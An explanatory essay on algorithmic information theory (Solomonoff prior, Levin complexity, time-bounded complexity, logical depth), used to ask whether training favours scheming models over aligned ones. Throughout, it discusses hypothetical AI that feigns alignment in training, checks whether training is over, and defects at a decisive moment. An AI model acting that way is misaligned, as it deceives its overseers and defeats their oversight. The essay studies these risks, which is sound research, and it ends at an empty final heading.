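# Speed priors, simplicity priors and time-bounded complexity: what each says about scheming

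## Choosing between hypotheses that fit the data equally well

Simplicity priors and speed priors are rules for ranking explanations that fit the same data. A simplicity prior favours explanations that take few bits to write down, and a speed prior gives low weight to explanations that are slow to compute. Both grew out of algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. AI safety researchers took them up because they worried that training might produce a scheming model, which performs well only because it has reasoned that doing so protects or advances a different goal. An aligned model has the intended goal stored in it and performs the task for that reason. The two could score exactly as well in training, so which one results depends on what else the training process favours. Theorists know best how to analyse preferences for short length and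 short running time.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A hypothesis, in this setting, is a program, a circuit or a neural network that fits the training data and also gives outputs on new inputs. Its prior is the weight that a learning process gives it before any data come in. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain how data then change the weights, by Bayes' theorem:

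P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

Here P(h) is the prior of hypothesis h, and P(D | h), the likelihood, is the probability that h assigns to the data D. The left-hand side is the posterior, the weight of h once the data are in. P(D) is the same for every hypothesis, so it drops out of any comparison between two of them:

P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

If both hypotheses reproduce the data equally well, the first bracket equals 1. The ratio after training is then exactly the ratio before it.

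In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) discusses a puzzle in which two hypotheses about emeralds fit the data equally well. One is that all emeralds are green, and the other is that emeralds found up to a certain date are green and all later ones are blue. Every green emerald found before the date fits both perfectly, so if the first hypothesis starts with three times the weight of the second, the odds are still three to one after a million such finds. By contrast, a hypothesis that each emerald is green with probability one half has its likelihood halved by every green find, so ten finds cut it by a factor of 1,024. Rathmanner and Hutter's remark that initial beliefs wash out over a long enough period therefore holds only for hypotheses that disagree about something the learner has observed, and the first two don't disagree about any observation until the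 date arrives.

Such rivals always exist. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) points out that for any observed string and any continuation of it, some hypothesis outputs the string followed by that continuation, so a perfect fit to the data is compatible with any prediction. Appealing to simplicity does not settle the choice unless we first choose a language. If "grue" means green until the date and blue afterwards, the second emerald hypothesis becomes the easier one to state. A hypothesis's length in bits is therefore meaningful only relative to a fixed description language.

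The same choice arises in training neural networks. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger describes a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one outline from red shapes of another. Sorting by colour and sorting by outline fit the training data equally well, but when the colours are swapped, the network consistently sorts by colour. Machine learning researchers call such a tendency an inductive bias, and it serves as the prior in arguments about scheming.

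A full Bayesian predictor would average the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) describes. But training produces only one model, so the chance of scheming depends on which hypothesis has the largest posterior or, if training behaves more like a random draw, on how likely each hypothesis is to be drawn.

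### Programs, steps and weights

Comparing hypotheses by length and speed requires a machine to run them on, usually a Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation. Its head reads a symbol on an endless tape, writes one, and then either halts or shifts to a neighbouring square, following a finite table of rules. This sequence counts as one step, and a program's running time is the number of steps it takes before halting. A universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine once it has a coded description of that machine on its tape. On a fixed universal machine, a program is a string of bits, and its length is the number of bits. Infinitely many programs perform any given task, and they can differ greatly in length and running time.

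A common simplicity prior gives each program the weight 2^(−length), the form behind Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction. Each extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits divide it by about a thousand. The weights must add up to at most one to work as probabilities. If every string of bits counted as a program, the sum would be infinite. The two strings of length one would contribute 1/2 each, the four strings of length two would contribute 1/4 each, and so on, which adds one to the total for every length.

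The remedy is to allow only a prefix-free set of programs, in which no program is the beginning of another. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give an example with the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111. The string 0111100 splits in only one way, into 0, 111, 10 and 0, because each code word shows where it ends. The four weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to one. No prefix-free set can exceed that total, a result called Kraft's inequality.

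The proof, which Shen (2015) gives in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, is geometric. It assigns each program the stretch of the line from 0 to 1 made up of numbers whose binary digits begin with that program. The program 0 gets the left half, 10 gets the next quarter, and a program of length n gets a stretch of length 2^(−n). Two stretches overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other, which never happens in a prefix-free set. The stretches therefore lie side by side on a line of length one, so their total length is at most one. The weight 2^(−n) is also the probability that n fair coin tosses spell out the program.

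There are several ways to make programs prefix-free. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) ends every program with an END command that appears nowhere else in it. Another way is to put the program's length in front of it in a self-delimiting form. According to Grünwald and Vitányi, this adds about 2 log₂ n + 1 bits to a program of n bits, or about 41 bits to a program of a million bits. The number of added bits is nearly the same for two programs of nearly equal length, so it hardly affects a comparison between them.

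Circuits provide a second way to count computation. A logic circuit is a loop-free network of gates that turns a fixed number of input bits into an output. Each gate computes a simple function such as AND, OR or NOT. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Depth is the time the circuit takes if all gates work in parallel. Checking whether eight bits are all 1 takes seven two-input AND gates, but the depth is seven if the gates form a chain and three if they form a balanced tree. Some definitions of size, including the one in *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), also count the input nodes, which adds the same constant to every circuit with the same number of inputs.

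### Why a scheming model may be shorter and slower

Hubinger argues that scheming models are simpler than aligned ones, using a deliberately crude picture of a model with three parts: a world model, a procedure for finding ways to reach a goal, and the goal itself. Any model that does well at a sufficiently hard task needs a good world model and a good search procedure, so Hubinger assumes that these two parts take the same number of bits in both cases and that only the goal differs in length. An aligned model has to contain the intended goal, which takes many bits to write out if it is complicated. A scheming model can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips. Its code doesn't need to specify the trainers' goal separately, because each time the model runs, it infers from its world model what the trainers want and that complying now will serve its own goal later. Making the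 trainers' goal more complicated therefore lengthens the aligned program but not the scheming program's goal.

How many bits this saves is open to dispute. Carlsmith (2023) observes in *Scheming AIs* that both models must already represent what the trainers want, since a scheming model has to play along with it. The aligned model then needs only a pointer to that concept. If the world model held 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit address would be enough to pick out any of them, so on this rough estimate a scheming model saves at most about 50 bits. Carlsmith adds that the scheming model's extra reasoning may need machinery of its own, which would reduce the saving. The 2022 post *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* makes the same point about a routine that checks whether the model is still in training. The claim that scheming models are shorter therefore assumes that the general search procedure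 can produce the scheming with few or no extra bits.

Speed favors the aligned model instead. It acts directly on its goal, while the scheming model must first reason from wanting gold coins to doing well in training, which takes extra steps. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), an earlier post by Hubinger, attributes the extra computation to checking whether training is over. Carlsmith expects this check to take more computation than the reasoning from goal to training performance, at least for models not far above human level, because the people running the training may stage false opportunities to catch a model that defects.

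*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* makes the speed argument nearly true by definition, because it counts computation as misbehaviour only if it does nothing for performance on the task. Any program that misbehaves on training inputs therefore uses more computation than one that does the same useful work without misbehaving. The weak point is that the available hypotheses may not include this second program. The post offers hope that they do, but no guarantee. Even if they do, the second program may be longer. If it does not derive the right behaviour from a goal of its own, it needs another source for that behaviour, and storing the intended goal takes bits.

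A scheming model might store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it, as Carlsmith notes, but the stored conclusion takes up space. Carlsmith roughly estimates that the derivation alone takes ten of the 10,000 serial steps in a large network, or 0.1 percent of the computation. Hubinger expects training to favour scheming models by default, partly because a strong preference for speed seems to make models generalise badly. Carlsmith instead guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, but allows that both could disappear in the noise of training.

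### Two programs to compare

In an invented example, aligned program A takes 1,000,000 steps on each input, while scheming program S takes 1,200,000 but is 40 bits shorter. Nobody has measured such a pair. Forty bits is a little under the ceiling in Carlsmith's estimate. The 200,000 extra steps are a high figure for the computation scheming adds. If it added only 0.1 percent, S would take about 1,000 more steps than A.

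A and S will serve as the test case for each measure. Only the difference in their lengths matters, so their total lengths can stay unspecified. A prior based only on length favours S, and one based only on running time favours A. For a prior that combines the two, the answer depends on its exchange rate, which is the amount of extra running time that offsets a one-bit reduction in description length.

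The comparison assumes that A and S give the same outputs on every training input. If they didn't, their likelihoods would differ and the data could distinguish the two programs. Hubinger justifies the assumption by imagining training that keeps adding difficult cases until any model that still scores perfectly must fully understand what the trainers want. The assumption excludes versions of S that sabotage their work during training, since sabotage would change some of the outputs. S could still do anything on inputs outside the training set, such as one that reveals that training has ended.

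## Priors that count only program length

To compare A and S by length alone, we can use Kolmogorov complexity, which measures exactly how short a description can be. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine print x and then halt. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that short. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, credits the idea to three people who arrived at it independently in the 1960s. Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, Andrei Kolmogorov a measure of information, and Gregory Chaitin an account of randomness.

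K suits finished strings, but a learner usually faces a sequence that is still growing. Theorists therefore switch to a monotone machine, which reads its program from left to right and writes its output from left to right, with no way to take anything back. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) write p → x when the machine has printed x after reading all of program p and nothing beyond it. The machine may then go on to print more. The monotone complexity Km(x) is the length of the shortest such p, and Solomonoff's prior M adds up the weights of all of them:

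M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all p with p → x

|p| is the length of p in bits. M(x) is also the probability that the machine prints something beginning with x when coin flips supply its program. The shortest such program alone contributes 2^(−Km(x)), so M(x) is at least that large. A learner predicts that the next bit after x is 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x). Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. Mathematicians call such a function a semimeasure.

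*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds the prior in a second way, as a weighted average of all the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. It lists these semimeasures and gives the i-th one the weight 2^(−K(i)). Troiani and Murfet (2026) say in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* that the two constructions agree up to a constant factor. The second shows clearly that hypotheses can be probabilistic.

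### The choice of machine

All of this depends on which universal machine we fix. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For a universal machine U and any other machine T, it states that

K_U(x) ≤ K_T(x) + b

where b depends on T but not on x. The proof is a recipe: write down a description of T, append T's shortest program for x, and let U imitate T. In Bédard's scheme, a machine whose number takes m bits to write adds 2m + 1 bits.

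Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, illustrates the theorem with an invented version of Python in which the programmer has to type every letter ten times. The language keeps Python's four-letter command for running quoted text as code, and quoted text needs no repetition. Any long program therefore needs only about forty more keystrokes than it would in Python, however long it is.

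Such a constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it might for A and S. Suppose two universal machines can each imitate the other by adding c bits to a program. Switching machines can then lengthen S by c bits and shorten A by c bits, so the gap between them can change by 2c. A 40-bit lead is certain to survive only if c is below 20. In Bédard's scheme, that requires each machine to be among the first thousand or so on the other's list. In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of the report on scheming, Carlsmith notes that discussions of complexity often ignore the constant, and is unsure when it might matter to an analysis like this one. The arithmetic suggests that it can matter for any gap of a few dozen bits.

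### Why M predicts well and why nobody can run it

M has one very strong property, called dominance. Take any machine T that turns coin flips into data, and let P_T(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. With probability 2^(−|T|), where |T| is the length of T's description, the first coin flips fed to the universal machine spell out that description. From then on the universal machine behaves as T does. Troiani and Murfet state the result as

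M(x) ≥ 2^(−|T|) × P_T(x)

Every computable probability distribution has such a machine. So if the true distribution is computable, M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true distribution gives it.

A bound on prediction errors follows. Take logarithms of both sides:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P_T(x) + |T|

The left-hand side is the total penalty, in bits, for the probabilities that a predictor using M assigned to what happened. It is at most |T| bits more than the penalty for a predictor using the true probabilities, no matter how long the sequence is.

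If a deterministic program p produces the data, a predictor using M makes at most |p| mistakes over an infinite sequence. Each time it predicts the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, so the value M assigns to the sequence so far drops by at least half. That value can't fall below 2^(−|p|), because p itself is in the sum. If a 1,000-bit program generates the world, the predictor therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes. For random data, Filan and colleagues cite a more general result. If a predictor that knows the true distribution has expected loss L, a suitable mixture of hypotheses has expected loss of at most L plus a term of order √L.

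The bound limits the number of mistakes but not their timing. That is a serious gap if one of the hypotheses is a scheming model, which may need only a single well-timed mistake. In the comments on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), one reader trusted bounds of this kind, and another answered that a hypothesis with goals of its own can wait arbitrarily long before making the false prediction that serves them. The mathematics does allow this, because a million correct predictions in a row do not use up any of the 1,000 permitted mistakes.

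No program can compute K. Bédard's proof turns an old paradox, about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", into a program. If some routine could compute K, a program could use it to search all strings in order for the first one with complexity above B, and print it. That program needs a fixed number of bits for its instructions, plus about 2 log₂ B + 1 bits to store B. If the instructions took 500 bits and B were 1,000, a program of about 521 bits would print a string whose shortest program is longer than 1,000 bits, which is a contradiction.

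M is incomputable too, and the mistake bound leads to a short proof. Suppose a program could compute M to any precision. A second program could then build a sequence by always choosing a next bit whose probability under M is below two thirds. Such a bit always exists, because at least one of the two has a probability of no more than one half. M shrinks by at least a third at every step along this sequence, so it tends to zero. This is a contradiction, because M can't fall below 2^(−|p|) on the sequence, where |p| is the length of the second program.

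A computer can approximate M from below by running every program in turn, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how much is still missing, because a program that has run for a billion years may still print x.

### Reasoning at run time is free

A slow program that prints x counts as much toward M as a fast one of the same length, because the formula for M includes each program's length but not its number of steps. A loop that runs 2^1000 times even gets more weight than one that runs 739,518,204 times, since the first number is shorter to write. Xu calls the resulting notion of simplicity unintuitive for this reason.

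In the running example, S is 40 bits shorter than A, so M gives it 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) times the weight. Both programs fit the training data perfectly, so training doesn't change that ratio. The 200,000 extra steps that S takes on each input don't affect its weight, and neither would 10^30. S can redo all its strategic reasoning on every run, and only the code that does the reasoning counts toward its length, whereas any conclusion that A stores in advance adds bits to A.

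### Optimizers inside the universal prior

In a 2016 post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that if someone based important decisions on M, agents inside M's hypotheses could end up controlling its predictions. Xu later set out the argument step by step, with rough numerical estimates.

Suppose people use M to predict what a certain person will type next. One program that fits the data simulates our whole universe and reads off the typing. The laws of physics may take few bits to specify, but locating that person's keyboard takes many more. Another program simulates a different universe, with simple laws, in which intelligent life evolves and spreads. Its inhabitants discover how simple their physics is and realise that programs simulating their universe carry significant weight in M. They work out where in other universes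 somebody might be using M to decide something important. Then they arrange for an easily read part of their own world, such as one cell sampled at regular intervals, to match the data that person is seeing. Their program predicts well, so it keeps its weight until the decisive moment, when they change the output.

Such a program meets the definition of a scheming model, although the scheming happens several layers down. Xu estimates its size using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The rule takes between 4 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might fit in 8 bytes, and instructions for reading the output might fit in 2. Xu puts the whole universe at 10 to 1,000 bytes, but guesses that the observations of someone about to make an important decision with M contain at least a million bytes of information.

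The rival program must also match those million bytes, and in fewer bits than the honest program, so the small size of the first figure doesn't settle anything. Xu thinks the rival program might manage this because the simulated civilization can be selective. It can ignore every world except those where somebody uses a version of M that happens to favour its own universe, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion. It can also ignore unimportant decisions, leaving about one in a thousand. Together these choices give the rival program an advantage of roughly 30 to 40 bits, because the honest program has to contain that information, while the civilization can work it out by thinking. These figures are guesses, as Xu says.

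Xu rejects the objection that a program that predicts correctly for a while and then switches must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. In Xu's argument, the program contains only the rules of a simulated universe, and the inhabitants decide to switch because of what they want. Taking the switch out would require additional code. This argument works because M weights programs only by length, so the billions of years of simulated history in which the decision takes shape don't reduce the program's weight. Whether it also works under speed priors, which penalize running time, is a separate question.

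Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* gives a version of the argument that doesn't involve alien civilizations. Some very short programs are powerful optimizers that combine a simple objective with a search procedure able to exploit huge amounts of computation. The shortest program that solves a sufficiently complex task is probably one of these. Many such optimizers would perform well in training because they would gain something from being selected, such as a chance to defect later. Most objectives, especially very simple ones, are not the intended one, so the shortest program that solves the task is unlikely to be aligned. Hubinger warns in a footnote that the argument doesn't apply directly to real machine learning systems.

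### Can the simulated agents find the output?

The alien version has drawn the most detailed criticism. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* disputes the step in which the inhabitants influence the output. On a monotone machine the output tape is write-only, so nothing that appears on it can affect the simulated world. The inhabitants can study their physics forever without learning which of its features get printed. In one example from the discussion, the machine has 80 instructions governing output, each with three equally likely settings, which gives 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. The inhabitants can't reduce that uncertainty, however intelligent they are, because the settings leave no evidence in their world.

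Christiano replied in the same discussion that the honest program has the same problem. It too needs a rule that extracts the right bits from a simulated universe, and those bits come from one particular camera on Earth that nobody designed to be easy to find. A civilization that wants to be read can build enormous structures, use the highest energies available and send its message through many channels at once. Christiano thinks it could reach far more output rules this way than happen to land on the camera. On this point Christiano's argument seems the better of the two, because only the difference in bits between the two programs matters. But it needs a civilization willing to devote resources to a project that never shows any sign of success, and the critic doubts that rational agents would do so.

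Wyeth started out as a sceptic but was partly persuaded in 2025, because M does not account for being computed inside the world it predicts. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, so it is no surprise that our data come from a sensor attached to a predictor rather than from the inside of a star. Under M, that location is a coincidence that takes many bits to specify, whereas a hypothesis in which somebody deliberately simulates decision-makers can specify it in few.

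Wyeth quotes a comparison by the forum writer Wei Dai, which supposes that the real universe and the simulators' universe have the same laws of physics. Both programs then contain those laws. The honest program adds our universe's starting conditions and a pointer to our planet, while the malign program adds the other universe's starting conditions and a pointer to one of its simulations. These additions could be about equally long. If the simulators run a trillion copies of our planet and each copy has as much weight as the original, the copies together outweigh it by a factor of 2^40. However, telling one copy from a trillion others can take 40 bits, which would cancel the gain unless the pointer to the real planet is just as long.

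Wyeth still guesses that M is probably not malign in practice, because many conditions would have to hold. The other universe must be simple, and life must evolve there without being written into its program. Life must also evolve early enough that a pointer to the right moment stays short. Its civilization must care about influencing other universes, have computing power to spare and perhaps coordinate with rivals attempting the same thing. There is also a counting argument that the threat fades over time. The simulators would intervene at pivotal moments, which have short descriptions, and there are only so many short descriptions. Each pivotal moment that passes without interference is therefore evidence against the hypothesis. Wyeth concedes that the threat could take a very long time to fade.

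Some commentators think the focus on M is a distraction. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the argument depends little on Solomonoff's theory and can be replaced by a more general one. A review beneath Xu's post names three ingredients that matter: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses framed entirely in terms of the agent's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out what kinds of universe contain simulators. Any sufficiently capable agent might have all three, in which case replacing M with something computable would not by itself remove the problem.

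### How many bits does a simpler goal save?

Hubinger's version is the one relevant to trained models, and it depends on how much shorter S is than A. Suppose S saves g bits on its goal but needs c extra bits of code that only a scheming model uses, such as a routine to check whether training is over. M then gives S 2^(g−c) times as much weight as A. Carlsmith's rough ceiling for g was 50 bits, which is about six characters of ordinary text. If the check needs even one short line of its own code, c exceeds g and M gives A more weight.

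Defenders of the argument can reply that c is zero, because a general planner can invent the check when it runs and M doesn't limit its running time. But A's running time is also unlimited, so A can store only a pointer to the intended goal and work out the details on every run. The two programs then differ in length only by the difference between their pointers.

Carlsmith illustrates that difference with a toy picture in which a model keeps its concepts in a numbered database, with low numbers for common or simple ones. Suppose the intended goal is at location 12,634 and some goal that would motivate scheming is in the first hundred. Their addresses take 14 and 7 bits respectively, leaving aside the few bits that mark where an address ends. S then saves 7 bits rather than 40, and M favours it by a factor of 128 rather than a trillion. If all hundred concepts would motivate scheming, together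 they would outweigh the aligned pointer by about 13,000 to one, because M adds up the weights of separate programs. That sum matters if training resembles a random draw from the posterior, but much less if training picks the single heaviest hypothesis.

Carlsmith doubts that even this is safe to assume. Someone who understands both pleasure and *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and passing things, has learned one simple concept and one complicated one, but it isn't obvious that pursuing the second takes more machinery than pursuing the first. The numbered database favors simple goals only if we assume that concepts that are easy to store are also easy to look up.

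The meaning of a saved bit depends on how simplicity is defined, and Carlsmith distinguishes several definitions. Hubinger imagines rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python and measuring the length of the code, which is close to Kolmogorov complexity. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, that the algorithm occupies. This measure doesn't depend on an arbitrary language, and it gives a clear reason why training would favor simpler algorithms, since they leave more parameters free for other tasks that raise the score. In a third usage, "simple" just means having a high prior probability. Carlsmith warns against this usage because it makes it true by definition that simple hypotheses are more probable.

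The first two notions can weigh the same saving very differently. Under M, saving 50 bits raises the prior probability by a factor of about 10^15. If the saving is instead counted as 50 parameters in a trillion-parameter network, it is one part in twenty billion, and freeing that much capacity would hardly change the score. Even a whole concept takes up little of the network. Carlsmith supposes that a trillion-parameter model spends at most 1 percent of its capacity on 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, so each takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the network. The argument for scheming therefore requires both a shorter program and training that rewards shortness about as steeply as M does, halving the probability for each extra bit. The second requirement is a claim about trained networks, which no theorem about M can establish.

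A preference that steep would also visibly affect the goals of scheming models. If training selected the shortest goal that leads to good performance, and the path it took didn't matter, then a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, because hydrogen is easy to specify. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe, and most stories about scheming assume a goal with some connection to the training task. That connection could be explained if concepts that come up often in training become shorter to specify as goals, but the intended goal comes up constantly in training, so A would become shorter as well.

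## Levin complexity and universal search

Levin complexity, written Kt, charges a program for its running time as well as its length. The charge for time is the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps:

Kt(x) = min over p of ( |p| + log₂ t(p, x) )

The minimum is over every program p that prints x and halts, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to do it. Each doubling of the running time adds one bit, so the total is the program's length plus about ten bits for a thousand steps, or about twenty for a million. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, round the logarithm up to a whole number and also define a conditional version, Kt(x | y), in which the program receives y and the length of y doesn't count toward the total. If x is the list of correct training outputs, y can be the list of training inputs.

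An n-bit string has a Kt of at least log₂ n, because writing it takes at least n steps. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) points out that Kt also can't be much more than n, because a program can simply contain the string. Regular strings have a much lower Kt than that. If a 50-bit loop prints a million zeros in two million steps, their Kt is at most 71.

### Where the logarithm comes from

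The logarithm comes from a search procedure that the mathematician Leonid Levin described in a two-page note, *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973). Levin recalls that he was excited by Kolmogorov's use of a universal machine to define complexity, and noticed that a similar construction gives a nearly optimal way to solve search problems. These are problems in which we can test a proposed answer but have no good method for finding one. Factoring is an example, since multiplying two numbers is much easier than recovering them from their product.

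Hutter's *Algorithmic Information Theory* starts with two candidate methods. Running both at half speed takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. With infinitely many programs, the shares of time must be unequal, and Levin search gives program p a share of 2^(−|p|), which is also its weight in M. A ten-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time, so if it needs t steps, it finishes after about 1,024 × t steps of the whole search. In general, program p finishes after about 2^|p| × t steps, and the logarithm of that number is |p| + log₂ t. Kt is therefore the logarithm of the time Levin search takes to produce a string.

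The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who notes that Levin credits Leonard Adleman with similar ideas, describes the search as a series of phases. Phase i works like this:

1. Take every program p of at most i bits.
2. Run it from the beginning for 2^(i−|p|) steps.
3. Test whatever it prints, and stop if the answer is correct.

If no answer passes, phase i + 1 begins and every program gets twice as many steps as before. In phase 10, a three-bit program gets 128 steps and a ten-bit program gets one.

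Universal search is optimal up to a constant factor, and the proof is short. Suppose some program p finds a correct answer in t steps, including the steps needed to test the answer.

- Phase i uses at most 2^i steps in total, by Kraft's inequality.
- p has enough time to finish in phase k = |p| + ⌈log₂ t⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
- All the phases up to and including k use at most 2 + 4 + … + 2^k steps, which is less than 2^(k+1).
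- Rounding up adds less than one to the logarithm, so 2^(k+1) is less than 4 × 2^|p| × t.

The search therefore takes less than 4 × 2^|p| times as long as p. That factor depends on p but not on the problem instance. So if a fast factoring program exists, Levin search's running time for factoring grows at the same rate as that program's, even though nobody knows the program.

The count leaves out the work of switching between programs. *On Kolmogorov Machines and Related Issues* notes that Levin's theorem first appeared without a proof, and gives the theorem for Kolmogorov–Uspensky machines. These machines can simulate one another while slowing down by only a constant factor, whereas an ordinary Turing machine can take on the order of t log t steps to simulate t steps of another machine.

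Unlike K, Kt can be computed, by running the same phases until x appears. If the logarithm is rounded up, x first appears in phase Kt(x). The search always finds x, because it eventually runs the program that simply contains x and prints it. A program that takes too long to print x can be ignored, because the logarithm of its running time alone exceeds the length plus log running time of the program that contains x.

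### How much the optimality is worth

The constant factor for a 1,000-bit program is 2^1002, or about 4 × 10^301. Hutter's guide gives such constants as the reason nobody can use the search in its plain form. Hutter's alternative, in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, looks for proofs that a program solves the problem within a certain time and runs the program with the best proven time bound. This reduces the factor to 5 but adds an even larger fixed delay. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), Levin similarly complains that the notion of an optimal algorithm ignores constant factors completely, whereas people who prove theorems must have some quite efficient way of guessing built in.

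A much cruder schedule, which numbers all programs and gives the k-th one a 2^(−k) share of the steps, is also optimal up to a constant factor. It gives the millionth program one step in 2^1,000,000, whereas Levin search would give it at least about one in 2^40. But it is only a constant factor slower than Levin search, because Levin search is itself a program on the list. Optimality up to a constant therefore doesn't show that 2^(−|p|) is the right share.

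The time term is better justified than the length term, because it appears under any fixed schedule. A program that needs t steps and gets a share r of the search's running time finishes after about t/r total steps, and the logarithm of that is log₂ t + log₂(1/r). The choice of schedule affects only the second term, which in Levin search is the program's length.

### A worked comparison

Suppose two programs give the same correct answer. One is 20 bits long and takes 1,000 steps, and the other is 30 bits long and takes 10. Levin search needs about 2^20 × 1,000 steps, or roughly 10^9, to get the answer from the 20-bit program, and about 2^30 × 10 steps, or roughly 10^10, to get it from the 30-bit program. Program length plus the base-2 logarithm of running time is 29.97 bits for the first program and 33.32 bits for the second.

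The 20-bit program has the lower Levin complexity even though it runs a hundred times as long, because being ten bits shorter offsets a factor of 1,024 in running time. The two would tie if it took 10,240 steps. In phase 30 of universal search, it gets 1,024 steps and finishes. The 30-bit program gets only one step in that phase and doesn't get the ten it needs until phase 34.

Levin also counts the time it takes to test an answer, so a speed advantage matters less when testing is slow. If testing takes a million steps, the programs need 1,001,000 and 1,000,010 steps in all. The difference in speed is then worth about a thousandth of a bit, and the 20-bit program wins by almost the full ten bits.

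When Levin search tests whether programs reproduce the training outputs, it returns the first program that passes. Up to rounding, this program has the lowest sum of length and log running time among those that pass. The test doesn't cover later inputs, so the search would return a scheming model if that model had the lowest sum. Schmidhuber's speed prior and its 2016 variant use the same kind of penalty to weight hypotheses.

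The logarithm also means that the time terms of a program's parts don't sum to the time term of the whole. Two routines of 1,000 steps each would have time terms of about ten bits as separate programs, but a program that runs both takes 2,000 steps and has a time term of about eleven bits. Hubinger's part-by-part comparison of models works for lengths, which can be summed, but it can't be extended to Kt by giving each part its own time term.

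In a more striking version of this effect, Kt lacks a property of K called symmetry of information. For K, describing two n-bit strings together takes as many bits as describing one and then the other given the first, up to a term of order log n. This fails for Kt because one long exhaustive search can produce a series of strings that each have high Kt on their own, and its running time counts only once. Hu, Manor and Oliveira (2026), in *Failure of Symmetry of Information for Randomized Computations*, proved that symmetry of information also fails when programs can use random bits.

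### A cap instead of a charge

A second way to take time into account is to set a limit in advance. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. The notation is confusingly close to Kt, but here t is a number that somebody has to choose. The two are related by

Kt(x) = min over t of ( K^t(x) + log₂ t )

In the example above, if no other program affects the result, K^t is 20 for any limit of at least 1,000 steps and 30 for any limit from 10 to 999. Finishing in half the permitted time does not lower K^t.

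A cap therefore either ignores extra reasoning or excludes the program that does it. Program A takes 1,000,000 steps on each input and S takes 1,200,000. With a limit of 2,000,000 steps per input, both qualify and S keeps its full 40-bit lead, as it does under M. With a limit of 1,100,000, S is excluded, however short it is. Under Kt, the same extra steps reduce S's lead by about a quarter of a bit.

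The cap favors the aligned program over S only if it falls between their running times. On Carlsmith's rough estimate of the extra computation, that gap is 1,000 steps wide. Setting the cap within it would require knowing the aligned program's running time to within one part in a thousand before having the program. Lowering the cap until almost no program fits would avoid this requirement, but it would select the fastest program regardless of length, and that program might be a lookup table, which stores an answer for each input instead of computing it.

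A cap is also more sensitive than Kt to the choice of machine. If a machine took twice as many steps to run every program, each program's Kt would rise by one bit and the ranking would stay the same. But a cap still set at 1,100,000 steps would then exclude A as well as S.

### Logical depth

Sometimes every short program for a string is slow. The physicist Charles Bennett's logical depth measures this. For an allowance of s extra bits,

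depth_s(x) = min { t(p, x) : p prints x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }

The logical depth of a string, at significance level s, is the running time of the fastest program that outputs the string and is at most s bits longer than the shortest program that does so. A string of a million zeros is shallow, and so is a typical random string, whose shortest description is little more than a copy of it. A deep string has a short description but takes a long time to compute from it, as the final state of a long simulation might.

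If the 20-bit program in the example is the shortest, and no program outside the example gives a lower depth, the depth is 1,000 steps for any allowance below ten bits and 10 steps for any allowance of ten bits or more. Kt is the best trade-off between program length and running time, which is the minimum over s of K(x) + s + log₂ depth_s(x).

Depth is a property of the data, not of any particular program, so it doesn't penalize S. It shows how much time extra bits can save. Suppose S is the only shortest program for the training outputs, and no program within 40 bits of S's length is faster than A. The depth is then 1,200,000 steps if no extra bits are allowed and 1,000,000 if 40 are. If the data are deep, even an aligned program must be slow or long, so a long running time isn't in itself a sign of scheming.

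No program can compute depth in general. If one could compute the depth of x at s = 0, we could take every program no longer than one that prints x from a plain copy, and run each for that many steps. The length of the shortest one that printed x would be K(x), which no program can compute in general.

### How hard Kt is to compute

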